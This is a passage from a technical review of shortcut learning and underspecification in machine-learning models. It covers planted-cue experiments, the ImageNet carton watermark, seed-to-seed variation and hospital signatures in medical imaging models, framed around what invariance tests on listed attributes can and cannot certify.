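When only the object misleads, the score is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20, and the model is right. If researchers retrain it on pictures with randomised backgrounds, the background's *s* drops to zero. The model relies on the object as much as before, with *s* still at 2.94, but the background no longer offsets it. The score therefore falls to 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the model is wrong. When both cues mislead, the same retraining raises the score from −3.68 to −0.74, so the model is still wrong, but by less.

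Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as researchers correct more cues, although accuracy on other groups can. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this. When Li and colleagues used labels for one cue, all four methods they tried shrank the combined gap, though most greatly widened the gap for the unlabelled cue.

Real networks mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Alavi added four cues (a corner patch, a tint, a border and faint stripes) to photographs of cats and dogs, and trained networks with every possible subset of the cues corrected. Correcting one more cue significantly changed accuracy in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. With eight cues planted and four corrected, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only uncorrected cues were misleading. The effect was much smaller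 in a more realistic test, which used photographs of birds and a network already trained on a large image collection. In that test, correcting the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when a watermark was misleading, and correcting the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points when the background was misleading.

The eight-cue experiment also exposed a weakness in testing one attribute at a time. Randomising a single cue rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found none of the eight cues in three of five training runs, whereas a test that measured the change in the network's score found them all. A model can therefore pass on every listed attribute while relying on all of them, if passing depends only on the final answer. CheckList's rule for sentiment models has this weakness, because it counts a failure only when the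 prediction changes.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also studied a shortcut that nobody had planted. They found it in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers had already examined how models trained on ImageNet rely on texture and background, but they did not usually consider watermarks. Many of the training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, typically the name of a factory or a contact person, and none of the validation pictures of cartons do. Maps of the pixels that most affect a prediction did not make the shortcut obvious, probably because the watermark usually lies on top of the carton.

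To measure how much models relied on the watermark, the researchers laid a translucent Chinese watermark over every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across models was 10.7 points, and every model in the main comparison lost at least three points. These models included versions of CLIP, which were trained on at least hundreds of millions of web pictures, some of which were also watermarked pictures of cartons.

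The overall drop doesn't measure the carton shortcut alone, because text across the middle of a picture also covers part of the image. One version of CLIP lost 4.4 points while the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 0.01 percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore also report how much better models do on real cartons with the watermark, where ResNet-50 gained 40 points.

The two measures can give opposite results about whether a correction worked. Training on restyled images, which scrambles texture so that a network has to use shape, reduced the overall drop from 26.7 points to 17.3 but raised the carton gain from 40 to 52. The network trained this way had less accuracy to lose, at 60.1% on clean pictures, but its drop was also smaller as a proportion of that accuracy. The researchers attribute the larger carton gain to the watermark, which restyling leaves legible and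 sometimes makes more prominent. Replacing backgrounds also leaves the watermark in place, because it lies over the object.

This result is fragile. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per category, so 12 points amounts to six carton pictures. On a newer validation set with ten cartons, the order reversed, with a carton gain of 70 points for the ordinary network and 40 for the restyled one. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, restyled images made both measures slightly worse, raising the carton gain from 30 to 36 points and the overall drop from 25.4 to 25.9. In that setting, every existing correction method they tried worsened at least one measure of reliance on watermarks, texture or background, but most of the increases were under 10%. This is much weaker evidence of amplification than the doublings and triplings in UrbanCars.

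An assessor who tested for watermarks could still have missed most of the problem. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.6 points with the Chinese characters used in ImageNet-W, 6.1 with the Chinese numerals from one to six, and 2.7 with a Japanese word. The researchers chose the characters that had the largest effect and looked most like the watermarks in the training pictures. An assessor who didn't know about the watermarked cartons would have had no reason to choose them.

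### Correcting several cues at once

Last Layer Ensemble is for cases where researchers know which types of shortcut to expect. For each type, they alter training images, for example by swapping the backgrounds, and train a separate final layer on the altered images. The layers are separate so that no single layer has to learn from alterations that interfere with one another. Another small classifier estimates which type of alteration a new image resembles and weights the final layers' answers accordingly.

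The method worked well on the cues it was built for. In UrbanCars, it left no gap larger than 5.9 points. On ImageNet, it reduced ResNet-50's watermark drop from 25.4 points to 6.2 and the carton gain from 30 to 10, with smaller improvements for texture and background. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set where nobody has identified the problematic cue, accuracy barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.3%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify shortcuts of unknown types, and recommend looking for shortcuts before applying it.

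In *MiMu*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce reliance on shortcuts without having to name them. They trained one network with a penalty for confident mistakes, then trained a second to imitate it while randomly masking parts of the input from the second network's attention, so that it couldn't depend on one small region. To test this, they added watermarks of varied size, colour and position to the training pictures. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.4% on tests with misleading watermarks, and from 77.1% to 80.2% on tests with misleading backgrounds.

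However, Zhao and colleagues scored the method only on named cues: background, watermark and texture in pictures, and shared words or phrases in text. The training method does not use those names, so its success on these cues is somewhat better evidence about an unnamed cue than Last Layer Ensemble's success is. But they also compared different amounts of masking on some of the same test sets, and they measured no other cues. Some of the gains may also come from a shift in the model's default answer. On pairs of questions with many words in common, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% when the questions differed in meaning, and fell from 85.2% to 69.8% when they were duplicates.

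### Demographic swaps in language models

Developers now train language models for invariance to listed attributes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,600 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. They marked the pairs where the person's race or gender should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions, and trained a small model on those.

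In this study, the reliance to be removed came from ordinary training. Developers commonly improve a model's answers using a reward model, a second model that scores them. The reward model here usually scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white person (69.0% of comparisons) or a man (73.8%). Training against its scores made the answers more helpful but also made them differ more between groups. The most successful correction took the answers written for both groups, changed the demographic words to match, and scored them all under the same prompt, so that any remaining difference in scores came from the answers themselves. All four corrections slowed the growth of bias, but none restored the invariance the model had before this training.

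Demir and colleagues measured no attribute outside their list. They cut three public benchmarks down to the same black/white and female/male comparisons, and in one of them fixed everyone's age at 30. The closest they came to testing another attribute was replacing group labels with names that suggest the same groups. Their results therefore don't cover religion, nationality or age.

One correction left a gap even within the listed attributes. It pushed the model towards the same next word for both prompts, and it did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests but poorly on free-form answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, the model recommended Black-led institutions and churches to a Black user and gave a white user generic advice. Passing a test on a listed attribute may therefore show invariance only for the form of output that the assessors checked.

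A few other studies have measured attributes they did not train on, with mixed results:

- *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that techniques aimed at racial bias lowered a combined score for language ability and lack of stereotyping by an average of 3.2 points on questions about professions. Since the score mixes the two, some of the loss may be poorer language.
- *Debias It Yourself* (2026) describes the opposite result. Training a model to counter gender bias also reduced its bias on dimensions that the training had not covered.
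- In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026), invariance training for an image model mostly carried over to gender and race words that the researchers had held back. For the neutral phrase "the face", however, the share of women selected fell further below parity.

Correcting a listed attribute can therefore help, harm or have no effect on an unlisted one, and assessors have to measure the unlisted attribute to find out which. The extra attributes in all three studies were familiar social categories, which are easier to think of than a feature such as a watermark on a carton.

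### How strong a cue has to be

The planted experiments show that a model can do well on a listed cue while relying heavily on another, and that correcting one can make the other more harmful. They can't show how often this happens in deployed models, because the researchers chose how many cues to plant and how closely each would match the label.

Results can depend on how strongly the planted cue correlates with the task or label. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted a cue in the prompts used to train language-model agents and varied how often it matched the type of task. When the match rate was 80% or higher, the agents learned to make needless searches on maths problems containing the cue. The habit largely vanished at 70% and below, though the researchers say the threshold may not hold for other cues or larger training runs. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical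 Imaging* (2026) reports that correction methods brought no substantial benefit on pictures of handwritten digits until the correlation exceeded 85%, while the pattern on chest X-rays was less regular.

UrbanCars and Alavi's cat and dog pictures use shortcuts planted at 95% strength, a level at which these effects are strong. The carton watermark came from ordinary web pictures, so nobody set its strength, but one natural case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

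## Retraining experiments: equal accuracy, different hidden reliance

Researchers can also look for hidden reliance without planting anything. They train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the copies. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, which sets details including the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The task gives no reason to prefer one seed to another. If two copies are equally accurate on ordinary test data but only one works well on pictures from a new camera, they must be using the pictures differently in a way the accuracy test did not detect.

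Such experiments also bear on a premise the runway assessors would need. They might hope that because their detector ignored twelve listed attributes, it will ignore the unlisted ones too.

### The models a pipeline could return

The standard account of underspecification comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a study that they first posted in 2020. They define the condition for a pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a model. Let *M* be the set of models the pipeline can choose from, and let *R*(*f*) be the risk of a model *f*, its average loss on new data from the same source as the training data. With *ε* for a margin too small to matter, the near-optimal models are

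*M*₀ = { *f* in *M* : *R*(*f*) ≤ lowest possible risk + *ε* }.

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of *M*₀. This is harmless if they all behave alike in use, but it is a problem if they agree only on data like the training data, because validation then gives developers no reason to prefer one over another.

Suppose that, in the world of ten binary digits, *x*₆ always equals *x*₁ in the data. Then the model that copies *x*₁ and the model that copies *x*₆ are both in *M*₀, and the random seed may determine which one training produces.

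D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the intended use, where the data favour the wrong rule. In an underspecified pipeline, a good model may well be among the near-optimal ones, and the developers may even have got it by luck.

### Fifty copies of an image network

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2.4 points on pixelated pictures. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart on the pixelated ones.

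Chance in the choice of test pictures can't explain a spread that large. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, so the standard deviation due to sampling is at most about 0.002. The spread on ordinary pictures is within that limit and may be mostly noise, but the spread on pixelated pictures is more than ten times the limit. Pixelation destroys the same information for every copy, so the differences must come from how each copy uses what remains.

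The researchers found similar differences in more practical tasks:

- Ten networks that look for eye disease in photographs of the retina performed alike on four familiar types of camera and differed on a fifth, which was not in their training data.
- One hundred versions of the language model BERT varied widely in gendered correlation, roughly how closely a model's answers about people follow the gender balance of their occupations. The researchers trained BERT on general text with five different seeds, then adapted each result to its task with 20 more.
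- Fifteen models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records differed in how much they relied on the timing of laboratory tests.

The kidney models are the closest example of what worries the certifier, because the timing of a blood test partly reflects hospital routine and not the patient's kidneys. But timing isn't purely a nuisance feature, since a doctor who orders a test at three in the morning may have a medical reason. The fifteen models came from five seeds and three types of network unit, so the seed does not account for all of the variation.

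### From one stress test to the next

The most important result for the runway assessors is that the retrained copies' results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. A copy that performed well under one distortion was often mediocre under another, so an assessor could infer little about the second result from the first.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the correlation between any two stress tests is *r* = 0.3. One result then accounts for only *r*², or 9%, of the variance in another. The best of fifty copies on the first test would score, on average, only about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean on the second.

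An assessor might reply that twelve weak indications add up to a strong one. They do add up, but slowly. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variance in an untested result that *k* tests can account for, using the best linear prediction, is

*k* × *r*² / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With *r* = 0.3, twelve tests explain 25% of the variance. Adding more tests raises this share only toward *r*, so even a thousand would leave about 70% unexplained, because each new test largely repeats what the earlier ones have in common. In practice the share is probably lower, since people tend to list attributes that resemble one another, such as rain and haze, and an attribute nobody thought of may have less in common with them.

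These correlations are between copies from one pipeline. A certifier comparing different designs might hope for stronger correlations, since a generally better model could be better on every test. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked different question-answering models by accuracy on several test sets, then by how much their accuracy fell when each of five known shortcuts did not work. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

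Tau for average reliance on the five shortcuts ranged from 0.81 with the most informative test set to 0.09 with the least informative. It also varied between shortcuts on the same test set. For AdversarialQA, a set of deliberately misleading questions, tau was 0.82 for reliance on how close an answer stands to words from the question, but only 0.24 for reliance on answer length. Choosing the model that looked most robust on the wrong test set could mean choosing one with 23% greater average reliance on shortcuts. A good record therefore gives some information across designs, but the assessor must already know the shortcut to find out how much.

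### Later retraining studies

Other researchers have since found the same contrast in different kinds of systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model to 460 hours of read English. They tested it on other recordings from the same collection and on a different collection, Common Voice. Every run started from the same released weights, so the seed could change little beyond the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training.

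Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained small image networks on handwritten digits and on pictures of Mars that may show frost. They stopped each run once it reached a set accuracy. They then ran a verifier on 100 pictures, which is a program that tries to prove that no pixel changes up to a given size can alter the network's answer. The table gives the spread between copies in percentage points, at the size of pixel change where the spread was largest.

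| Task | Copies | Spread measured as | Ordinary test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2-billion-parameter model | 6 | range of word error rates | 0.04 | 8.57 (Common Voice) |
| Speech, 8-billion-parameter model | 3 | range of word error rates | 0.06 | 2.66 (Common Voice) |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | standard deviation | 0.057 | 28.9 (pictures proved robust) |
| Frost on Mars | 10 | standard deviation | 0.198 | 11.8 (pictures proved robust) |

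Of the six smaller speech models, the one with the lowest error on familiar recordings had the highest error on Common Voice. Developers usually choose a seed by its error on familiar recordings, so they would have picked the model that did worst on new speakers.

More test data did not make the copies agree. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the sampling uncertainty in a measure of inequality between accents shrank ninefold, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.273 to 1.219. More, and more varied, training data did help. The seed affected fairness measures more than a large change in audio compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours of training data, but in only 6 at 960 hours. Extra passes through the same 460 hours did not reduce the variation between seeds.

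In Le and Cao's experiments, the verifier had five minutes per picture, so a picture without a proof may be one that it could not finish. Part of the spread in their figures may therefore come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify.

### Evidence about one set of weights

Assessors test one particular set of weights. If the runway team retrains its detector, for example to add photographs of a new airport, it gets another model from the near-optimal set, and the 240,000 comparisons were made on a detector no longer in use. Likewise, if a team cites published tests of a network with the same architecture, those tests were run on different weights. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat such results as statements about individual checkpoints, the saved weights from one training run.

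Developers could instead train many copies with different seeds and certify the best. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that a large gain from changing it gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task. This matters less for certification than for comparing methods, because a proof about fixed weights is valid however the developers chose them. But the proofs cover only the pictures the researchers selected. Le and Cao split their 100 pictures into two halves and checked whether copies that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation never fell below 0.966 for handwritten digits, but it was as low as 0.311 for the Mars pictures, so the best copy on one half of those could easily be ordinary on the other.

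In medical imaging, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, worked out what seed variation does to claims that one method beats another. The usual calculation considers only the uncertainty from a limited number of test patients. For methods that outline organs or tumours, they added a term for each method's variation between seeds, *δ*:

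variance of the difference = (sampling variance per patient) / *n* + *δ*ₐ² + *δ*ᵦ².

Only the first term shrinks as the number of test patients, *n*, grows. With *δ* at one percentage point for both methods, the standard error can't fall below 1.4 points. If one method leads by one point, the chance that the other is really better is still about 24%, even with unlimited patients. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a lead generally has to exceed three points to be convincing.

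Their study is a simulation that takes *δ* from earlier experiments on a few hundred patients each, and they expect less overall variation in larger datasets. The added terms also matter only for claims about methods. A certifier can leave them out only if the test results come from the exact model that will enter service, rather than from another run. In language models, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed moved scores about twice as much as the 3.4-point sampling error expected from a test of 1,000 questions.

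### When accuracy predicts behaviour elsewhere

A large body of evidence suggests that equally accurate models usually do behave alike on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared each one's ordinary accuracy with its accuracy on shifted data, meaning data that differ from the training data in some systematic way. For most shifts the results lay close to a line,

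Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + *b*,

where Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models on newly collected pictures, and for 98.4% among 162 models on satellite pictures from later years. In the cases they examined, changing a model's size, settings or length of training moved it along the line but not off it.

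This is strong evidence about average accuracy under those shifts but weaker evidence about reliance, because a shortcut shared by all the models can lower every score while leaving the results on a line. This might happen with the watermark in ImageNet.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no such line, including one between hospitals in Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from a new hospital. Randomly altering the training images reduced this variation considerably but did not remove it.

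Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy after a data shift. Plotting the two accuracies against each other, Wenzel and colleagues had earlier found rising, flat and vertical lines and shapeless clouds of points, but never a falling line. Teney and colleagues identify the vertical line as a sign of underspecification, since models on it have the same ordinary accuracy but different accuracy after the shift. They reproduced the vertical line on Camelyon17 by plotting only models trained for the same number of passes through the data.

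Teney and colleagues saw a falling trend when they followed individual networks from pass to pass. The trend became obvious when they added models deliberately trained to rely on different features. Those extra models show what is possible rather than what a developer is likely to get. However, the team also found falling patterns, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets using only standard training methods. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes one way the reversal can happen. With coloured digits and some wrong labels in the training data, the line sloped down when networks fitted the wrong labels completely and sloped up when training stopped early.

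Models with higher ordinary accuracy may often have higher shifted accuracy partly because of how researchers build their test sets. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular sets lack the changes that would make a shortcut harmful. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful cases within such sets. On 71,433 chest X-rays from a source outside the training data, the correlation across models between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 found by the search, the correlation was −0.60.

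With so many possible subsets, a search might find a negative correlation by chance. To guard against this, the researchers checked their subsets on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The size of the effect varied a lot. In a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 of 3,929 pictures.

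Methods that predict how accurate a model will be on new data have the same problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods failed on datasets whose subgroups involved a strong spurious correlation, but not when researchers grouped pictures by category. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a useful guide for many shifts, but it is least dependable when a feature the model relies on stops correlating with the right answer. The runway assessors can't tell which kind of shift their detector will face unless they know which features it relies on.

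### Fifty language models that mostly agree

Retrained copies don't always differ much. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. Only two runs stood out, and both had shown sudden jumps in training error. The models' internal representations of grammar and meaning also remained similar across seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports a median gap of 0.020, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best and worst of three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical test and training set-up.

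Individual answers were less stable than average scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found values of about 0.5 on the individual answers. On a question with four options and a chance agreement of 25%, that means two copies gave the same answer about 62% of the time. This doesn't prove that they relied on different features. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and small models that don't know an answer may simply guess differently.

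Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. If they are right, unreliable tests could also explain some of the variation in gendered correlation among the BERT models.

The stability is good for developers who want repeatable results, but it would not satisfy a certifier who wants to rule out reliance on irrelevant features. Retraining can reveal reliance on a feature only if some copies rely on it more than others. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, all used the handwritten digit and ignored the vehicle, so comparing them would have shown no difference in reliance.

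## Case records from medical imaging

In medical imaging, researchers have repeatedly found models relying on features that nobody had planted or thought to list. Hospitals use different machines, labels and routines, and these often correlate with how ill the patients are. Most of the studies also describe how researchers found the feature, which matters to an assessor who has only a list of attributes.

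### How the features came to light

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

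A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. Oddly, it also did better on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays combined than on either set alone, scoring 0.805 on Mount Sinai's and 0.733 on the NIH's.

The likely reason is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH's. A program could ignore the patient's lungs, rank every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and still do well on the mixture. If Mount Sinai supplies a share *a* of the X-rays with pneumonia and a share *b* of those without, this program scores

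AUC = ½ + ½ × (*a* − *b*).

Here *a* is about 0.92 and *b* about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

They then trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place on the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions of the image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

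Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's without error in 6,254 images. The researchers understood why only after looking through the images by hand. The emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, and the archive stored its X-rays with the colours inverted, so air looked white. Few assessors would have listed colour inversion beforehand as an attribute to test.

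The COVID-19 detectors of 2020 followed a similar course. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited models of a type that dozens of studies had proposed. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built hundreds of variants, saw accuracy drop on new datasets, and only then looked for the cause. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports that the parts of the images that influenced the models included the left-right tokens, the image corners and the patient's diaphragm. Training on images from a single region, which should have reduced the confounding, led to a similar drop in accuracy. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", so the audit is evidence about what models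 learn rather than about harm to patients.

Doctors often mark a suspect mole with violet surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested whether the ink affected a skin-cancer detection network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared its results on the same lesions with and without the ink. The network's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when the ink was present.

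This was a good invariance test, but someone first had to think of testing ink, and the result covered only ink. In a later study, Winkler, Sies and Fink added scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras print on the image. Four of the scale bar designs reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, while sensitivity, the share of melanomas caught, did not change significantly.

### How much an X-ray reveals

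Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99. On other hospitals' collections, it was still between 0.91 and 0.98, with the lowest figures for Asian patients. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, with AUCs from about 0.8 to 0.96.

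The researchers then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. They checked whether a candidate factor could be used to predict race by itself, and whether the networks could still predict race from images without it.

| Candidate explanation | What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Both, without the image | 0.61 |
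| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.57 and 0.61 (two collections) |
| Several together | Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Disease | X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94 and 0.96 |

None of these explains the result, because the first five inputs contain too little information and the networks did nearly as well as before on the last two sets of images.

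Gichoya and colleagues also could not find where in the image the information was. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They still performed well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could not tell that the image was an X-ray. The networks did better than chance even on images of four pixels by four. Restricting training to one hospital or one type of equipment made little difference, which is evidence against the networks relying on a hospital signature like the one in the pneumonia study.

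The tests do not rule out every other explanation. Clipping bright areas may leave some bone visible, and the researchers accept that many weak cues together could explain part of the result. When they trained on data with diseases equally distributed, the AUC was 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest. The finding also does not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from heart ultrasound were less accurate, generalised poorly between institutions, and seemed to depend on known confounders.

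In the X-ray case, race was on the usual lists of sensitive attributes, but the image properties that carry it were not, and a team that looked for them could not identify them. An assessor who doesn't know what to edit can't make two X-rays that differ only in those properties.

In a study published in 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health trained networks on knee X-rays to predict a deliberately absurd target, whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts the number of X-rays at over 25,000. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

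Knee X-rays don't show what people eat, so the networks probably relied on things that happened to correlate with diet in this group of patients, such as which clinic took the X-ray and on which machine. They could also predict the year of the X-ray. When the researchers removed differences between sites or manufacturers, the networks used other patterns instead. Hill says in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a model prevented from learning one such element "will instead learn another it previously ignored". This resembles the planted-shortcut experiments, except that here nobody knows how many cues there are.

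### Decodable and used

Hill and colleagues caution that a model's ability to learn a variable "merely establishes potential". It does not mean that the model uses that variable when trained for another task. People often omit this caution when they cite such studies.

A feature *φ* is decodable if some function *g* can recover it from the input, so that *g*(*x*) ≈ *φ*(*x*). Unlike reliance, decodability does not depend on the diagnostic model. If a network can learn to recognise the hospital from an X-ray, the X-ray contains that information, but a pneumonia detector may or may not use it.

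Zech and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients in every group had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new X-rays from the two hospitals and from Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
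|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The X-rays came from the same two hospitals each time, so there is no reason to think the hospital became harder to recognise. But a network could gain more by recognising it when the two hospitals' pneumonia rates were further apart. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the two hospitals. When the rates were far apart, it did much better on X-rays from the two hospitals and worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the improvement at the two hospitals is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

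Gichoya and colleagues showed that race is decodable, and they state that their work did not establish any new disparity in performance. They later combine the finding with earlier reports of unequal accuracy and conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability". That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. A diagnostic model could be less accurate for one group because of worse labels or different rates of disease, without using race-related features. Researchers would need something like the five groups above, or an edit like the surgical ink, to settle the question.

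Decodability is not a reason for a certifier to fail a model, since probably every medical imaging model would fail by that standard. But it does mean that the model can learn to use the cue whenever it helps predict the training labels.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

The most active recent work is in pathology, where a scanner photographs stained slices of tissue. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many unlabelled images. It turns each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a small classifier trained on the embeddings makes the diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in the model's embeddings can spread to every diagnostic tool built on it, and one foundation model can serve many.

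In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches covering five types of cancer from five medical centres. A simple classifier recovered the centre from one model's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, and the type of cancer with 83%. To see which mattered more, they looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar embeddings, and computed

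robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre).

Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2.

They also partly showed that classifiers use information about the centre. Their classifier labelled each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, so they could trace each mistake to the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer. If the centre did not matter, about a fifth of those neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. For the worst model, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of those neighbours did. This is clear evidence about that classifier, but a developer might train a better one on the same embeddings.

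*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and a public benchmark called PathoROB. *Nature Communications* published the paper in June 2026. In one of its cases, described in analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy ones.

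Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the best illustration of why decodability alone is a poor guide. For each image they measured the average distance *a* to the nearest images of the same tissue type from other centres, and the average distance *b* to the nearest images of a different type from the same centre. Their margin is

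(*b* − *a*) / (*b* + *a*),

which is positive when tissue type matters more than the centre and negative when the centre matters more.

For lymph node images, the medical centre could be recovered from all 20 pathology models with 91% to 100% accuracy. But the margin was zero or negative for 12.9% of images with Virchow2 and 99.3% with Hibou-L. Both the centre (96% and 100%) and the presence of a tumour (99% and 97%) were easy to recover from these two models.

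Models that revealed the centre more completely tended to have worse margins, so the small differences in decodability were informative. The margins also predicted how much classifiers relied on the centre. When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the centre increasingly matched the diagnosis, models with better margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 at familiar centres and between 0.64 and 0.85 at new ones.

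### Whether newer and larger models do better

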